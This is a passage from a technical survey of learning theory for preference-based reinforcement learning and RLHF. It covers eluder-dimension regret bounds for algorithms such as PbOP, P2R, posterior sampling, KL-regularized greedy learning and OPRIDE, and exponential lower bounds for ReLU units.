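For $\epsilon=0.01$ this fails from $n=70$ onwards. The eluder dimension is therefore between 34 and 69.

In $d$ dimensions the same argument gives a bound of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$. Chen and colleagues use this bound for preference functions that are linear in $d$ features of a pair of trajectories. If an increasing link function acts on the linear score, their bound on the eluder dimension gains a factor of $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio between the link's largest and smallest slopes. For the logistic link, $r^2$ is 1.6 when scores stay between $-1$ and 1, and about 1,400 when they range from $-5$ to 5, because the link is nearly flat at the extremes.

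### One good response among many

Now take $n$ responses to one prompt and $n+1$ candidate rewards. Candidate $f_k$ gives 1 to response $k$ and 0 to all others, and the last candidate, $f_0$, gives 0 to everything. List the responses in order. When response $k$ comes up, $f_k$ and $f_0$ have agreed perfectly on everything before it, and they differ by 1 now. Every response is thus independent of its predecessors, and the eluder dimension is exactly $n$ for any tolerance below 1. (Without $f_0$ it would be $n-1$, since the last response would hold no surprise. Chen and colleagues write $\ge$ where the definition above has $>$, which would let each response appear twice. The factor of two doesn't matter to their bounds.)

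With a million responses, the log size of this class is 13.8, and a likelihood confidence set at 95% confidence needs a slack of only 16.8. The class is also easy to fit in the usual sense, since $f_0$ is wrong on a randomly drawn response at most one time in a million, whichever candidate is true. But even if every trial revealed the exact reward, a learner would need about 500,000 trials on average to find the good response, and it would incur a regret of 1 on nearly all of them. Using comparisons instead changes little, since comparing response 1 with each of the others still yields $n-1$ surprises.

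The best-known measure of richness in supervised learning is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class can produce every pattern of zeros and ones. Here it is 1, because no candidate marks two responses as good. Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) explains why measures of this kind are not enough for analysing exploration. A rare input contributes little to the average error in supervised learning, but a learner searching for high reward may need that input.

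The difficulty comes from this class's lack of structure. A failed trial eliminates only one candidate, whereas in the linear class a trial of one response gives information about all responses with similar features. Small neural networks can also single out one input among a great many, so their eluder dimension can be very large.

### Why the widths add up slowly

To turn the eluder dimension into a regret bound, let the learner observe a noisy value at one input $x_t$ per round. After each round it fits the least-squares function $\hat f_t$ to all its data and keeps the confidence set

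$$\mathcal{F}_t = \Big\{ f\in\mathcal{F} : \sum_{s<t} \big(f(x_s)-\hat f_t(x_s)\big)^2 \le \beta \Big\}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the squared radius of the set. If $\beta$ is of order $\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number at a fine scale, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set contains the true function in every round. As with likelihoods, noise can make a wrong candidate fit better than the true function only by an amount logarithmic in the number of candidates.

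The width $w_t(x)$ is the largest difference at $x$ between two members of $\mathcal{F}_t$. An optimistic learner picks the input with the highest value under any member of the set. That value is at least the best true value, so the loss in round $t$ is at most the amount by which some member's value at $x_t$ exceeds the true value there, which is at most $w_t(x_t)$. The regret is therefore at most the sum of the widths at the chosen inputs.

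The key lemma says that large widths are rare. Write $d$ for $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\epsilon)$. Then the number of rounds with $w_t(x_t)>\epsilon$ is at most

$$\left(\frac{4\beta}{\epsilon^2}+1\right) d.$$

The proof bounds the number of disjoint groups of earlier inputs on which $x_t$ can be $\epsilon$-dependent when the width at $x_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$. In that case, two members $f$ and $g$ of $\mathcal{F}_t$ differ by more than $\epsilon$ at $x_t$. If $x_t$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on a group, the squared differences between $f$ and $g$ on that group must sum to more than $\epsilon^2$, since otherwise $f$ and $g$ would differ by at most $\epsilon$ at $x_t$. With $m$ disjoint groups, the sum over all past inputs therefore exceeds $m\epsilon^2$. But $f$ and $g$ are each within $\sqrt\beta$ of $\hat f_t$ on the past data, so this sum is at most $4\beta$, and $m$ must be less than $4\beta/\epsilon^2$.

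Next, we go through the inputs from all rounds with large width in order, placing each in one of $m$ bins whose contents it is $\epsilon$-independent of, if there is one. By the definition of the eluder dimension, no bin can hold more than $d$ inputs. If there are more than $md$ inputs, some input therefore cannot be placed, so it is $\epsilon$-dependent on the contents of all $m$ bins. By the previous step, this is possible only if $m<4\beta/\epsilon^2$, and the lemma follows.

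To sum the widths over $T$ rounds, sort them from largest to smallest. By the lemma, the $i$-th largest is at most $\sqrt{4\beta d/(i-d)}$ once $i>d$, as long as it exceeds $1/T$. The widths below $1/T$ add up to at most 1, and for functions with values between 0 and 1 the $d$ largest widths add up to at most $d$. With the eluder dimension taken at scale $1/T$, this gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T w_t(x_t) \le 1 + d + 4\sqrt{\beta\, d\, T},$$

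which is of order $\sqrt{d\,\log\mathcal{N}\,T}$ once $T$ is large. The covering number enters because the confidence set must be wide enough to keep the truth, and the eluder dimension because each direction of disagreement takes rounds to remove. Russo and Van Roy's regret bound also covers posterior sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible function instead of the most favourable one. For ordinary reinforcement learning with numerical rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* gives a regret bound in terms of the same two quantities.

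### How PbOP chooses what to compare

In preference-based learning, the learner observes only comparisons, never the value at a single input. Chen and colleagues adapt the argument to this setting with an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). In each of $K$ episodes, it runs two policies to get one trajectory from each, then asks the judge which trajectory is better.

PbOP doesn't need a reward function. It learns the preference function $\mathbb{T}(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, the probability that the judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, from a class whose members only have to satisfy $\mathbb{T}(\tau_1,\tau_2)+\mathbb{T}(\tau_2,\tau_1)=1$. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. This is weaker than it looks, because even cyclic preferences can satisfy it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each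 70% of the time, a policy that chooses each response a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against anything. The regret adds up, for both policies in each episode, how far the winning probability of $\pi^*$ against them exceeds one half:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^2 \Big(\mathbb{T}(\pi^*,\pi_{k,i})-\tfrac12\Big).$$

Since both policies count, the learner can't explore for free by pairing a good policy with a poor one.

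At the start of each episode, PbOP fits $\hat{\mathbb{T}}_k$ by least squares to the judge's past answers, coded as 0 and 1. It then keeps every preference function whose summed squared distance from $\hat{\mathbb{T}}_k$ on the past pairs is at most $\beta = 8\log(2K\mathcal{N}/\delta)$. The bonus for a pair of trajectories is the width of this set at that pair.

If the dynamics are also unknown, PbOP needs a confidence set for the transitions. A common method fits a transition model to predict the value of the next state. Without rewards there is no value function to predict, so PbOP uses the function of the next state for which predictions differ most across the models in the confidence set. Each step of a trajectory has its own bonus, and the sum of these bonuses bounds the error from planning with the estimated dynamics.

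PbOP uses the bonuses to form a set $\mathcal{S}_k$ of policies that could still be the best. A policy belongs to this set if its estimated winning probability against every other policy, plus the bonuses, is at least one half. The algorithm then picks the two policies in the set whose comparison has the largest expected bonus.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, and A's estimated probability of beating B is 0.8, with a bonus of 0.1. Response C is new, so its estimated probability of beating either is 0.5, with a bonus of 0.6. B's most favourable chance against A is $0.2+0.1=0.3$, which is below 0.5, so B drops out. PbOP then compares A with C. It would never compare C with itself, because every candidate preference function gives that comparison a probability of 0.5, so the bonus is zero.

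### From bonuses to regret

Choosing the most uncertain pair makes it possible to bound the regret with the width-sum lemma, which covers only the pairs shown to the judge. The loss in an episode depends on how well the learner knows the comparison between $\pi^*$ and the policies it ran, and the judge never sees that comparison. Suppose the dynamics are known. Since $\pi_{k,1}$ is in $\mathcal{S}_k$, the estimated probability that $\pi^*$ beats it is at most one half plus the expected bonus of that pair. The true probability can be higher by at most one more such bonus. With high probability $\pi^*$ is also in $\mathcal{S}_k$, so the learner could have compared $\pi^*$ with $\pi_{k,1}$, and the pair it chose has at least as large an expected bonus. The same argument applies to $\pi_{k,2}$, so the two policies together lose at most four times the expected bonus of the chosen pair, and the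 lemma bounds the sum of these bonuses over episodes.

The full theorem of Chen and colleagues includes the cost of learning the dynamics. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) \le \tilde O\left(\sqrt{d_{\mathbb{P}}\,H K \log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{P}}/\delta)}+\sqrt{d_{\mathbb{T}}\,K\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{T}}/\delta)}\right),$$

where $d_{\mathbb{P}}$ and $d_{\mathbb{T}}$ are the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes at scale $1/K$, $\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{P}}$ and $\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{T}}$ are their covering numbers at the same scale, and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The horizon $H$ appears only in the first term, since a trajectory contains $H$ transitions but the judge gives one answer about the whole of it. For a language model that writes a response as a single action, only the second term remains.

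The hidden constants are large. With known dynamics, the argument above gives a regret of about $16\sqrt{\beta\, d_{\mathbb{T}} K}$. This improves on the trivial bound $K$ only when $K$ exceeds $256\,\beta\, d_{\mathbb{T}}$, which is 2,048 times the product of the eluder dimension and the logarithm in $\beta$. For 4,096 frozen features, with the eluder dimension and the logarithm both set to 4,096, the guarantee becomes informative after 34 billion comparisons, whereas ignoring the constant would give 17 million. Nobody has tried to make these constants small, so the larger figure reflects the proof technique more than the difficulty of the problem.

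For linear classes, however, the upper bound's dependence on the dimension is tight. If the transition model has $\tilde d_{\mathbb{P}}$ features and the preference function has $\tilde d_{\mathbb{T}}$, the upper bound is $\tilde d_{\mathbb{P}}\sqrt{HK}+\tilde d_{\mathbb{T}}\sqrt{K}$ up to logarithms, and Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of order at least $\tilde d_{\mathbb{P}}\sqrt{K}+\tilde d_{\mathbb{T}}\sqrt{K}$ on some problem. They start from a task in which the learner receives a 0-or-1 score for each trajectory, and reduce it to preference learning. The learner can turn two scores into a preference by favouring the trajectory with the higher score and flipping a coin for ties. Any algorithm for preferences therefore also solves the problem with scores, and known lower bounds for linear bandits and ordinary reinforcement learning carry over. The upper and lower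 bounds still differ by a factor of $\sqrt H$ in the transition term, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the upper bound is loose.

No such match exists for general classes. Regret of order $n$ is unavoidable for the class with one good response, but a large eluder dimension doesn't by itself prove that a problem is hard.

PbOP requires a comparison in every episode, even when all surviving candidates predict the same answer. The P2R method of Wang and colleagues skips such comparisons. PbOP is also computationally inefficient, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it has to search over policies that depend on the whole history.

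Chen and colleagues extend the algorithm to $n$ trajectories per episode, with the judge comparing every pair separately. For the same total number of trajectories, the preference term falls by a factor of order $\sqrt n$, but the judge must make more comparisons. Eight trajectories per episode require 28 comparisons, or 3.5 per trajectory, compared with 0.5 when each episode has two. The analysis requires these separate pairwise answers, and they leave open the case where the judge gives a single ranking of all $n$.

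### Several imperfect judges

PbOP's guarantee assumes that every answer comes from the same preference function. In practice the answers may come from many annotators or from other models, and these disagree. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, allow $M$ sources to judge each pair. In every episode the learner runs one policy and compares its trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let $p_k^*$ be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory, and $p_k^m$ the probability that source $m$ does. The sources answer independently given the pair, and each has a budget for its deviations:

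$$\sum_{k=1}^K |p_k^m-p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

The fixed reference makes planning simpler than in PbOP. Each policy has its own winning probability against the reference, so the learner can run the single policy with the highest optimistic estimate.

An obvious way to use the $M$ answers is to average them and proceed as before. Averaging reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the sources share. A confidence set that allows only for noise may then exclude the true preference function, and an optimistic learner can follow the error for many episodes. Shi and colleagues show that the regret can reach order $\omega\sqrt K$, relying for the main step on earlier work on linear bandits with corrupted feedback. Their own algorithm gives less weight to episodes in which the surviving candidates disagreed strongly relative to the earlier data. A biased answer does most damage there, since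 few other answers can correct it. The algorithm also works with a weighted sample of past episodes, which adds a small approximation error $\epsilon$. Its regret is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d_{\mathbb{T}}K\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{T}}/\delta)}{M}}+\omega\,(d_{\mathbb{T}}+d_{\mathbb{P}})+\sqrt{d_{\mathbb{P}}HK\log(\mathcal{N}_{\mathbb{P}}/\delta)}+HK\epsilon\right).$$

Compared with PbOP's bound, the preference term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt M$, and the deviations add a term proportional to $\omega$. The transition term is unchanged, because more feedback on a trajectory gives no more information about the dynamics. The proof reuses the width-sum argument from the single-source case and only sketches how the weights keep the contribution of $\omega$ additive.

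Some dependence on $\omega$ is unavoidable. Suppose one of two actions beats the reference with probability $\tfrac12+\omega/K$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12, $ while every source answers by flipping a fair coin. The deviations stay within the budget, and the answers contain no information about which action is better. Averaged over the two choices of better action, any learner picks the worse one half the time and loses $\omega/2$ in total. Combining this with the statistical term gives a lower bound of order $\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\,\omega\}$, up to logarithmic factors.

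For 10,000 episodes and four sources, $\sqrt{K/M}$ is 50. Ignoring constants and dimensions, further sources stop helping once $\omega$ exceeds 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point per comparison. With $\omega=10$, plain averaging could have regret of up to 1,000, compared with about 60 for the weighted method.

The budget is a strict condition because Shi and colleagues give each source its own fixed reward, and the budget must hold whatever the learner compares. A learner that can reproduce a disputed pair at will could do so in every episode, so the sources may deviate by at most $\omega/K$ on any such pair. If annotators' tastes persistently differ by a few percentage points, $\omega$ grows in proportion to $K$, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss goes to zero. The factor $d_{\mathbb{T}}$ in the upper bound tightens the condition further. With 4,096 features,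 the $\omega$ term alone exceeds the trivial bound once the average deviation passes 0.024 percentage points.

The learner also has to know $\omega$, or an upper bound on it, to set its weights and confidence radii. If the true deviations exceed the chosen bound, the only remaining guarantee is that the regret is at most $K$.

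## Online algorithms with fewer queries, posterior sampling or KL regularization

Other online algorithms query the judge less often than PbOP, replace its search over a confidence set with posterior sampling, or use the KL penalty that language-model training adds to the reward. Most of their bounds still depend on the eluder dimension and the log size of the class, but the KL penalty makes it possible to prove bounds without the eluder dimension.

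### Asking only when the candidates disagree

The preference-to-reward interface (P2R) of Wang and colleagues uses a judge's comparisons to supply the numerical rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm requires. P2R first runs a random policy once to obtain a reference trajectory $\tau_0$. When the algorithm requests a reward for a trajectory $\tau$, P2R computes the difference $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ under every reward function $r$ in its confidence set. If these values vary by less than $2\epsilon_0$, P2R returns any one of them without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge makes $m$ comparisons between $\tau$ and $\tau_0$, and P2R estimates the difference by applying the inverse link function to the share that $\tau$ wins. It then discards every candidate reward function whose squared errors on the differences estimated so far sum to more than $\epsilon_0^2/4$.

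Suppose $\epsilon_0=0.05$, the link is logistic, and the surviving rewards give $\tau$ a lead anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The spread of 0.4 exceeds 0.1, so P2R queries comparisons. If $\tau$ wins 60% of them, the measured lead is $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$, and only rewards that give $\tau$ a lead between 0.38 and 0.43 survive. If these rewards give the next trajectory a lead between 0.31 and 0.38, the spread is only 0.07, so P2R returns a value such as 0.35 without a query.

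Each time P2R asks, at least one survivor is wrong about the new lead by $\epsilon_0$ or more, although it fits all the leads measured before. The trajectories that reach the judge therefore form a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension counts, and there are at most $\bar d$ of them, where $\bar d$ is the eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon_0$ of a slightly enlarged reward class. To keep the true reward in the set, the errors of up to $\bar d$ measured leads must stay small in total. This requires $m$ to be of order $\bar d/(\epsilon_0^2\alpha^2)$, up to logarithms, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link. The total number of questions is then

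$$\tilde O\left(\frac{\bar d^{\,2}}{\alpha^2 g(\varepsilon)^2}\right),$$

where $g(\varepsilon)=2\epsilon_0$ is the error in the rewards that the reinforcement learning algorithm tolerates while still finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy. No covering number appears. Because P2R measures each lead so precisely, its union bound runs over at most $\bar d$ trajectories instead of over all the candidates.

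Reaching that precision takes many queries. With $\bar d=10$, $\epsilon_0=0.05$, rewards between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof imply about 44 million answers about a single pair, because the winning probability has to be accurate to within 0.08 percentage points. The answers must also be independent, which is implausible when a person sees the same pair repeatedly. Wang and colleagues themselves raise this doubt about a variant in which the judge ranks $K$ trajectories at once. The variant cuts the number of queries by a factor of up to $K$ by putting copies of the same two trajectories in one ranking.

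The saving is relative to a learner that measures every trajectory's reward this accurately, not to PbOP, which asks only one question per episode. For a table with $S$ states and $A$ actions, P2R needs on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ questions, so the bound on questions is usually larger. The number of questions also depends on the tolerance $g$. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm that uses $C$ episodes tolerate errors of $1/C$, but the number of questions then grows as $C^2$.

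The enlarged class is there because P2R works with leads, and a lead under $r$ is $r$ minus a number that depends on $r$. The proof therefore uses the class $\bar{\mathcal R}$ of all functions $r+c$ with $r$ in the reward class $\mathcal R$ and $c$ between $-H$ and 0. For linear rewards the offset amounts to one extra feature, and $\bar d$ stays of order $d$. For general classes Wang and colleagues prove

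$$\dim_E(\bar{\mathcal R},\epsilon) \le \frac{216\,H}{\epsilon}\,\dim_E(\mathcal R,\epsilon/2)^{1.5}.$$

With $H=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, an eluder dimension of 10 gives a bound of about 137,000, and the query bound depends on the square of that number. In terms of the original class, the query bound grows as the cube of the eluder dimension and as $1/g^4$. This is probably pessimistic, because the proof divides the range of offsets into short intervals and keeps only the part of the sequence that falls in the fullest interval. Wang and colleagues give no example of a class that needs so many queries.

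P-OMLE avoids some of this overhead by building the preference data into the reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps likelihood confidence sets for rewards and transitions, plans optimistically over both, and has the judge compare each round's trajectory with $\tau_0$ once. The reward part of its sample complexity is of order $H^2\bar d\log|\mathcal R|/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, which is linear in $\bar d$ but again depends on $\log|\mathcal R|$. Because P-OMLE requires a comparison in every round, hard-to-learn transitions also increase the number of comparisons.

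When no reward explains the preferences, Wang and colleagues look for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. PbOP's analysis assumes that such a policy exists, which is no restriction if policies may be randomized, because one then always exists. Finding it becomes a zero-sum game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the task. If preferences depend only on the final states, each player can separately run an algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary changes from episode to episode. For comparisons of whole trajectories, they adapt the likelihood-based method, and the preference part of its sample complexity is $d_{\mathcal M}\log|\mathcal M|/\varepsilon^2$, where $\mathcal M$ is the class of preference functions and $d_{\mathcal M}$ is its eluder dimension. The slope $\alpha$ does not appear because the loss is a difference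 in winning probabilities.

### Drawing a value function at random

*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) applies posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, to trajectory comparisons. In each episode, the algorithm draws an action-value function $f$ from the posterior, runs the policy that is best under $f$, and has the judge compare the result with a trajectory from the previous episode's policy. An action-value function gives the total reward to expect from taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards. When there is only one step, it is a reward function. Each candidate $f$ implies a reward for every step, which is its value at that step minus its expected value at the next one. Summing these rewards along two trajectories gives the probability of each answer from the judge, and multiplying the probabilities of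 all past answers by a prior gives the posterior.

Posterior sampling uses a random draw in place of optimism. If the true function comes from the prior, then given the data so far, the drawn function and the true one have the same distribution. So the value that the drawn function predicts for its own best policy equals, on average, the value of the truly best policy. The expected regret is then the average gap between the value the drawn function predicts for that policy and what the policy earns. This guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for every possible reward.

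That gap is a sum of Bellman residuals, one per step. A Bellman residual is the difference between the candidate's value for an action and the true reward plus the candidate's own best value at the next step. The Bellman eluder dimension $d_{BE}$ applies the idea of the eluder dimension to these residuals, averaged over distributions of states and actions. For a single step the residual is the candidate reward minus the true one, and $d_{BE}$ is at most the ordinary eluder dimension. The regret over $T$ episodes is at most of order

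$$H\,\kappa\,\sqrt{d_{BE}\;T\;\log\big(H\,\mathcal N_{[\,]}/\delta\big)},$$

where $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the link's smallest slope. The bracketing number $\mathcal N_{[\,]}$, at a scale of order $1/T$, enters through the radius of a likelihood confidence set, much as in FREEHAND. Here the confidence set exists only in the proof.

Feng and Fu call this the first eluder-type regret bound for RLHF, although PbOP and P-OMLE already had such bounds. Their value of 2 for $\kappa$ under the logistic link can't be right, because the logistic slope never exceeds $1/4$. Over reward differences from $-10$ to 10, the correct value is about 22,000.

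A more basic difficulty is that $d_{BE}$ and $\mathcal N_{[\,]}$ must be measured on a class that contains every posterior the data could produce, and a mixture of candidates needn't itself be a candidate. A linear class stays linear when the mixtures are added. For a finite class, $T$ yes-or-no answers can produce up to $2^T$ posteriors, so the log size of the enlarged class can reach $T\log 2$. The bound then grows linearly in $T$ and is vacuous, as Feng and Fu acknowledge. They leave open which other classes remain small. Drawing from the exact posterior is also the computational bottleneck, and the theorem doesn't cover practical substitutes, such as picking a random member of an ensemble of networks.

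### What the KL penalty changes

Language-model training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically the model before preference training. With the reward bounded between 0 and 1, the objective is

$$J_\eta(\pi) = \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of the log ratio between their probabilities under $\pi$ and $\pi_0$. A large $\eta$ means a weak penalty.

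For one prompt, the expected reward is linear in the response probabilities. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on one response, and a tiny change in the estimated rewards can move everything to another. The KL divergence is strongly convex in the probabilities, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as some quadratic. Subtracting it makes the objective strongly concave, with the single maximum

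$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r^*(x,y)}.$$

Substituting this back shows that a policy $\pi$ loses exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)/\eta$. A learner with an estimate $\hat r$ plays the policy of the same form with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. Its log probabilities are off by about $\eta(\hat r-r^*)$, and the KL divergence between two nearby policies is quadratic in that error. Wu and colleagues use the resulting bound

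$$J_\eta(\pi^*)-J_\eta(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \eta\;\mathbb E_{\pi'}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big],$$

where $\pi'$ again has this form, for some mixture of $\hat r$ and $r^*$.

Suppose response A's true reward is 0.1 higher than B's, but the learner estimates that it is 0.1 lower. Without the KL penalty, the learner picks B and loses 0.1. With the penalty, $\eta=1$ and a reference policy that picks each response half the time, the learner picks B with probability 52.5%, instead of the 47.5% it would use if it knew the true rewards, and loses 0.005. If the true and estimated gaps are both half as large, the loss falls to 0.05 without the penalty and to 0.00125 with it.

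This turns square-root regret into logarithmic regret. After $t$ comparisons, the estimate's typical error is of order $1/\sqrt t$. Over a million rounds, $1/\sqrt t$ sums to about 2,000, while its square, $1/t$, sums to about 14.

The penalty also makes exploration bonuses unnecessary. For any estimate with values between 0 and 1, the resulting policy gives each response between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under $\pi_0$. So the learner can never stop trying a response merely because it lost its first few comparisons. In the greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues, each round draws one response from the current policy and one from $\pi_0$, gets a comparison, refits the reward by maximum likelihood and switches to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret under the Bradley–Terry model is

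$$O\big(e^{\eta}\; d\;\log(NT/\delta)\big)$$

for a class of $N$ rewards. The eluder dimension $d$ appears here in a summed form. It adds up, over the worst sequence of pairs, the squared disagreement at each new pair relative to the disagreement on earlier ones, counting each term as at most 1. This is the quantity that the width-sum lemma controls, except that the widths now enter squared and no $\sqrt T$ arises. For linear rewards $d$ itself grows with $\log T$, so the bound is strictly of order $\log^2T$.

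For offline data, Wu and colleagues need no eluder dimension at all. If both responses in each pair come from $\pi_0$, their theorem asks for

$$6\,\eta\, e^{2\eta+1}\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, growing as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The eluder dimension isn't essential online either, when $\eta$ is fixed. Every policy that the greedy learner plays covers the responses of $\pi_0$ to within a factor $e^\eta$, so one can apply the offline argument after each round. That gives a regret of order $\log(NT/\delta)\log T$ at the price of a higher power of $e^\eta$. For a reward class with a moderate covering number and a huge eluder dimension, this is a large improvement.

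The exponential factor decides whether it is useful. With 1,000 candidates, 95% confidence and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the offline formula gives 119,000 comparisons at $\eta=1$ and 78 trillion at $\eta=10$, which corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1. Wu and colleagues note that an earlier optimistic algorithm by Zhao and colleagues has logarithmic regret without the factor $e^\eta$, and they leave open whether greedy sampling needs it. Their simulations don't test this, since they use small linear problems with six responses and $\eta=1$. There greedy sampling and optimism converge at similar rates, with slightly higher regret for greedy sampling. (XPO, another algorithm for the penalized objective, obtains optimism by adding a term to a standard training loss.)

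The penalty also makes the optimal policy easier to match. In the earlier class with one good response among a million, if $\pi_0$ chooses uniformly and $\eta=10$, the optimal penalized policy picks the good response only 2.2% of the time. A learner that always uses $\pi_0$ has regret of 0.0022 per round, compared with nearly 1 under the unpenalized objective. Low penalized regret therefore doesn't mean that the learner has found the good response.

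Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for general preferences, stated in terms of the size measures of the preference class. The target here is a regularized counterpart of the von Neumann winner, namely the equilibrium of a game in which both players are subject to the KL penalty.

### Choosing questions from a fixed dataset

A robotics laboratory may have many recorded trajectories and few labels. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which pairs from a fixed set of trajectories the judge compares. Choosing the pairs on which the candidate rewards disagree most can waste queries on behaviour no good policy would show.

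The version of OPRIDE that they analyse keeps a confidence set of functions that assign a total reward to each trajectory. For each survivor it computes the best policy by pessimistic planning on the recorded data, which gives a set of policies that might be optimal. It then looks for two of these policies and two surviving rewards such that the rewards disagree most about how far one policy is ahead of the other. The judge compares one trajectory from each policy. After $K$ questions and with $N$ unlabelled trajectories, the expected shortfall is at most of order

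$$\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\log(N|\mathcal Q||\Pi|)}{N(1-\gamma)^2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d_E\,\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma<1$ gives less weight to later steps. In the first term, $C^\dagger$ measures how well the recorded data cover the relevant behaviour, and $\mathcal Q$ and $\Pi$ are the classes of value functions and policies. The second term accounts for learning preferences. In it, $d_E$ is the eluder dimension of the class $\Delta\mathcal R$ of reward differences between trajectories, and $\kappa$ measures how nonlinear the link is. More unlabelled trajectories shrink only the first term.

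In the experiments, OPRIDE replaces the confidence set with an ensemble. It trains several reward networks and a value function for each, then picks the pair of recorded trajectories on which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value. After the last query, it lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary most, which limits the effect of overestimated rewards.

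Every method in the main comparison received ten answers per task. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OPRIDE's normalized scores average 67.3 (the paper reports 65.3, which doesn't match its per-task scores), against 57.0 for the best earlier method. On six maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the corresponding averages are 56.8 and 52.8. The choice of questions can greatly affect the score. On the peg-insertion task, with the same discount rule, the score was 13.8 with random questions, 9.7 with questions chosen by disagreement, and 79.0 with OPRIDE's questions.

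Yang and colleagues see their theorem as consistent with success after about ten questions, but it can't explain that success for large reward classes. With $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can fall more than 100 short of the optimum, so a bound above 100 is uninformative. At $K=10$, the preference term is below 100 only if $\kappa\, d_E\log(K|\Delta\mathcal R|)$ is below 1,000, ignoring constants. For a linear class with 4,096 features, $d_E$ alone exceeds 1,000.

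Some of the scores also depend little on the preference answers. Yang and colleagues trained the same offline algorithm on deliberately wrong rewards. With zero reward, it scored 57.5 on the pushing task, where OPRIDE scored 59.1. With the true reward negated, it scored 44.0 on the soccer task, where OPRIDE scored 45.4. On the sweeping task, however, it scored 29.0 with zero reward, while OPRIDE scored 78.5.

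## How large the eluder dimension of a neural network is

For rewards that are linear in $d$ fixed features, the eluder dimension is of order $d$, up to a logarithmic factor. A single nonlinear unit can make the eluder dimension exponential in $d$.

### A lower bound for one ReLU unit

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$, so it outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, study single units on the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$,

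$$f_{\theta,b}(x)=\mathrm{relu}(\langle\theta,x\rangle+b),\qquad \|\theta\|^2+b^2\le R^2,$$

and prove that for every $\epsilon<R/4$ the eluder dimension of this class is at least

$$\left(\frac{R}{4\epsilon}\right)^{d/2}.$$

To illustrate the proof with numbers, take $R=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. For a unit vector $u$, set $\theta=u/2$ and $b=-0.49$. This unit outputs 0.01 at $u$ and is nonzero only where $\langle u,x\rangle>0.98$, which on the sphere means within 11.5 degrees of $u$. Choose as many unit vectors as possible with no two closer than 11.5 degrees. Each vector has its own unit, which outputs 0.01 there and zero at all the others. In any ordering, each vector's unit equals the zero function on every earlier vector but differs from it by 0.01 on the vector itself. (The definition requires a difference slightly larger than $\epsilon$, and the limit on the weights leaves room to scale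 the units up.) Every vector is therefore independent of its predecessors, as in the class with one good response among many.

In the plane, 31 such vectors fit. In 20 dimensions, the region within 11.5 degrees of a vector makes up only about $4\times10^{-15}$ of the sphere. If no further vector fits, these regions cover the whole sphere, so there must be more than $2\times10^{14}$ of them. The formula gives $25^{10}$, or about $10^{14}$. (For very small $\epsilon$ the exponent should be $(d-1)/2$, because the sphere is a surface of dimension $d-1$.)

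Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) independently prove an exponential lower bound in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They state a larger exponent, $d-1$, but their proof places the vectors only about $\epsilon$ apart. Each unit must output zero at the neighbouring vectors, which requires a distance of about $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Correcting this roughly halves the exponent.

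The same lower bound applies to any larger network that can reproduce these units, for instance by setting its other weights to zero, because adding functions to a class never lowers its eluder dimension. For a hidden ReLU layer on 4,096 frozen features, with the same $R$ and $\epsilon$, the bound is about $10^{2863}$, provided the feature vectors can point in any direction.

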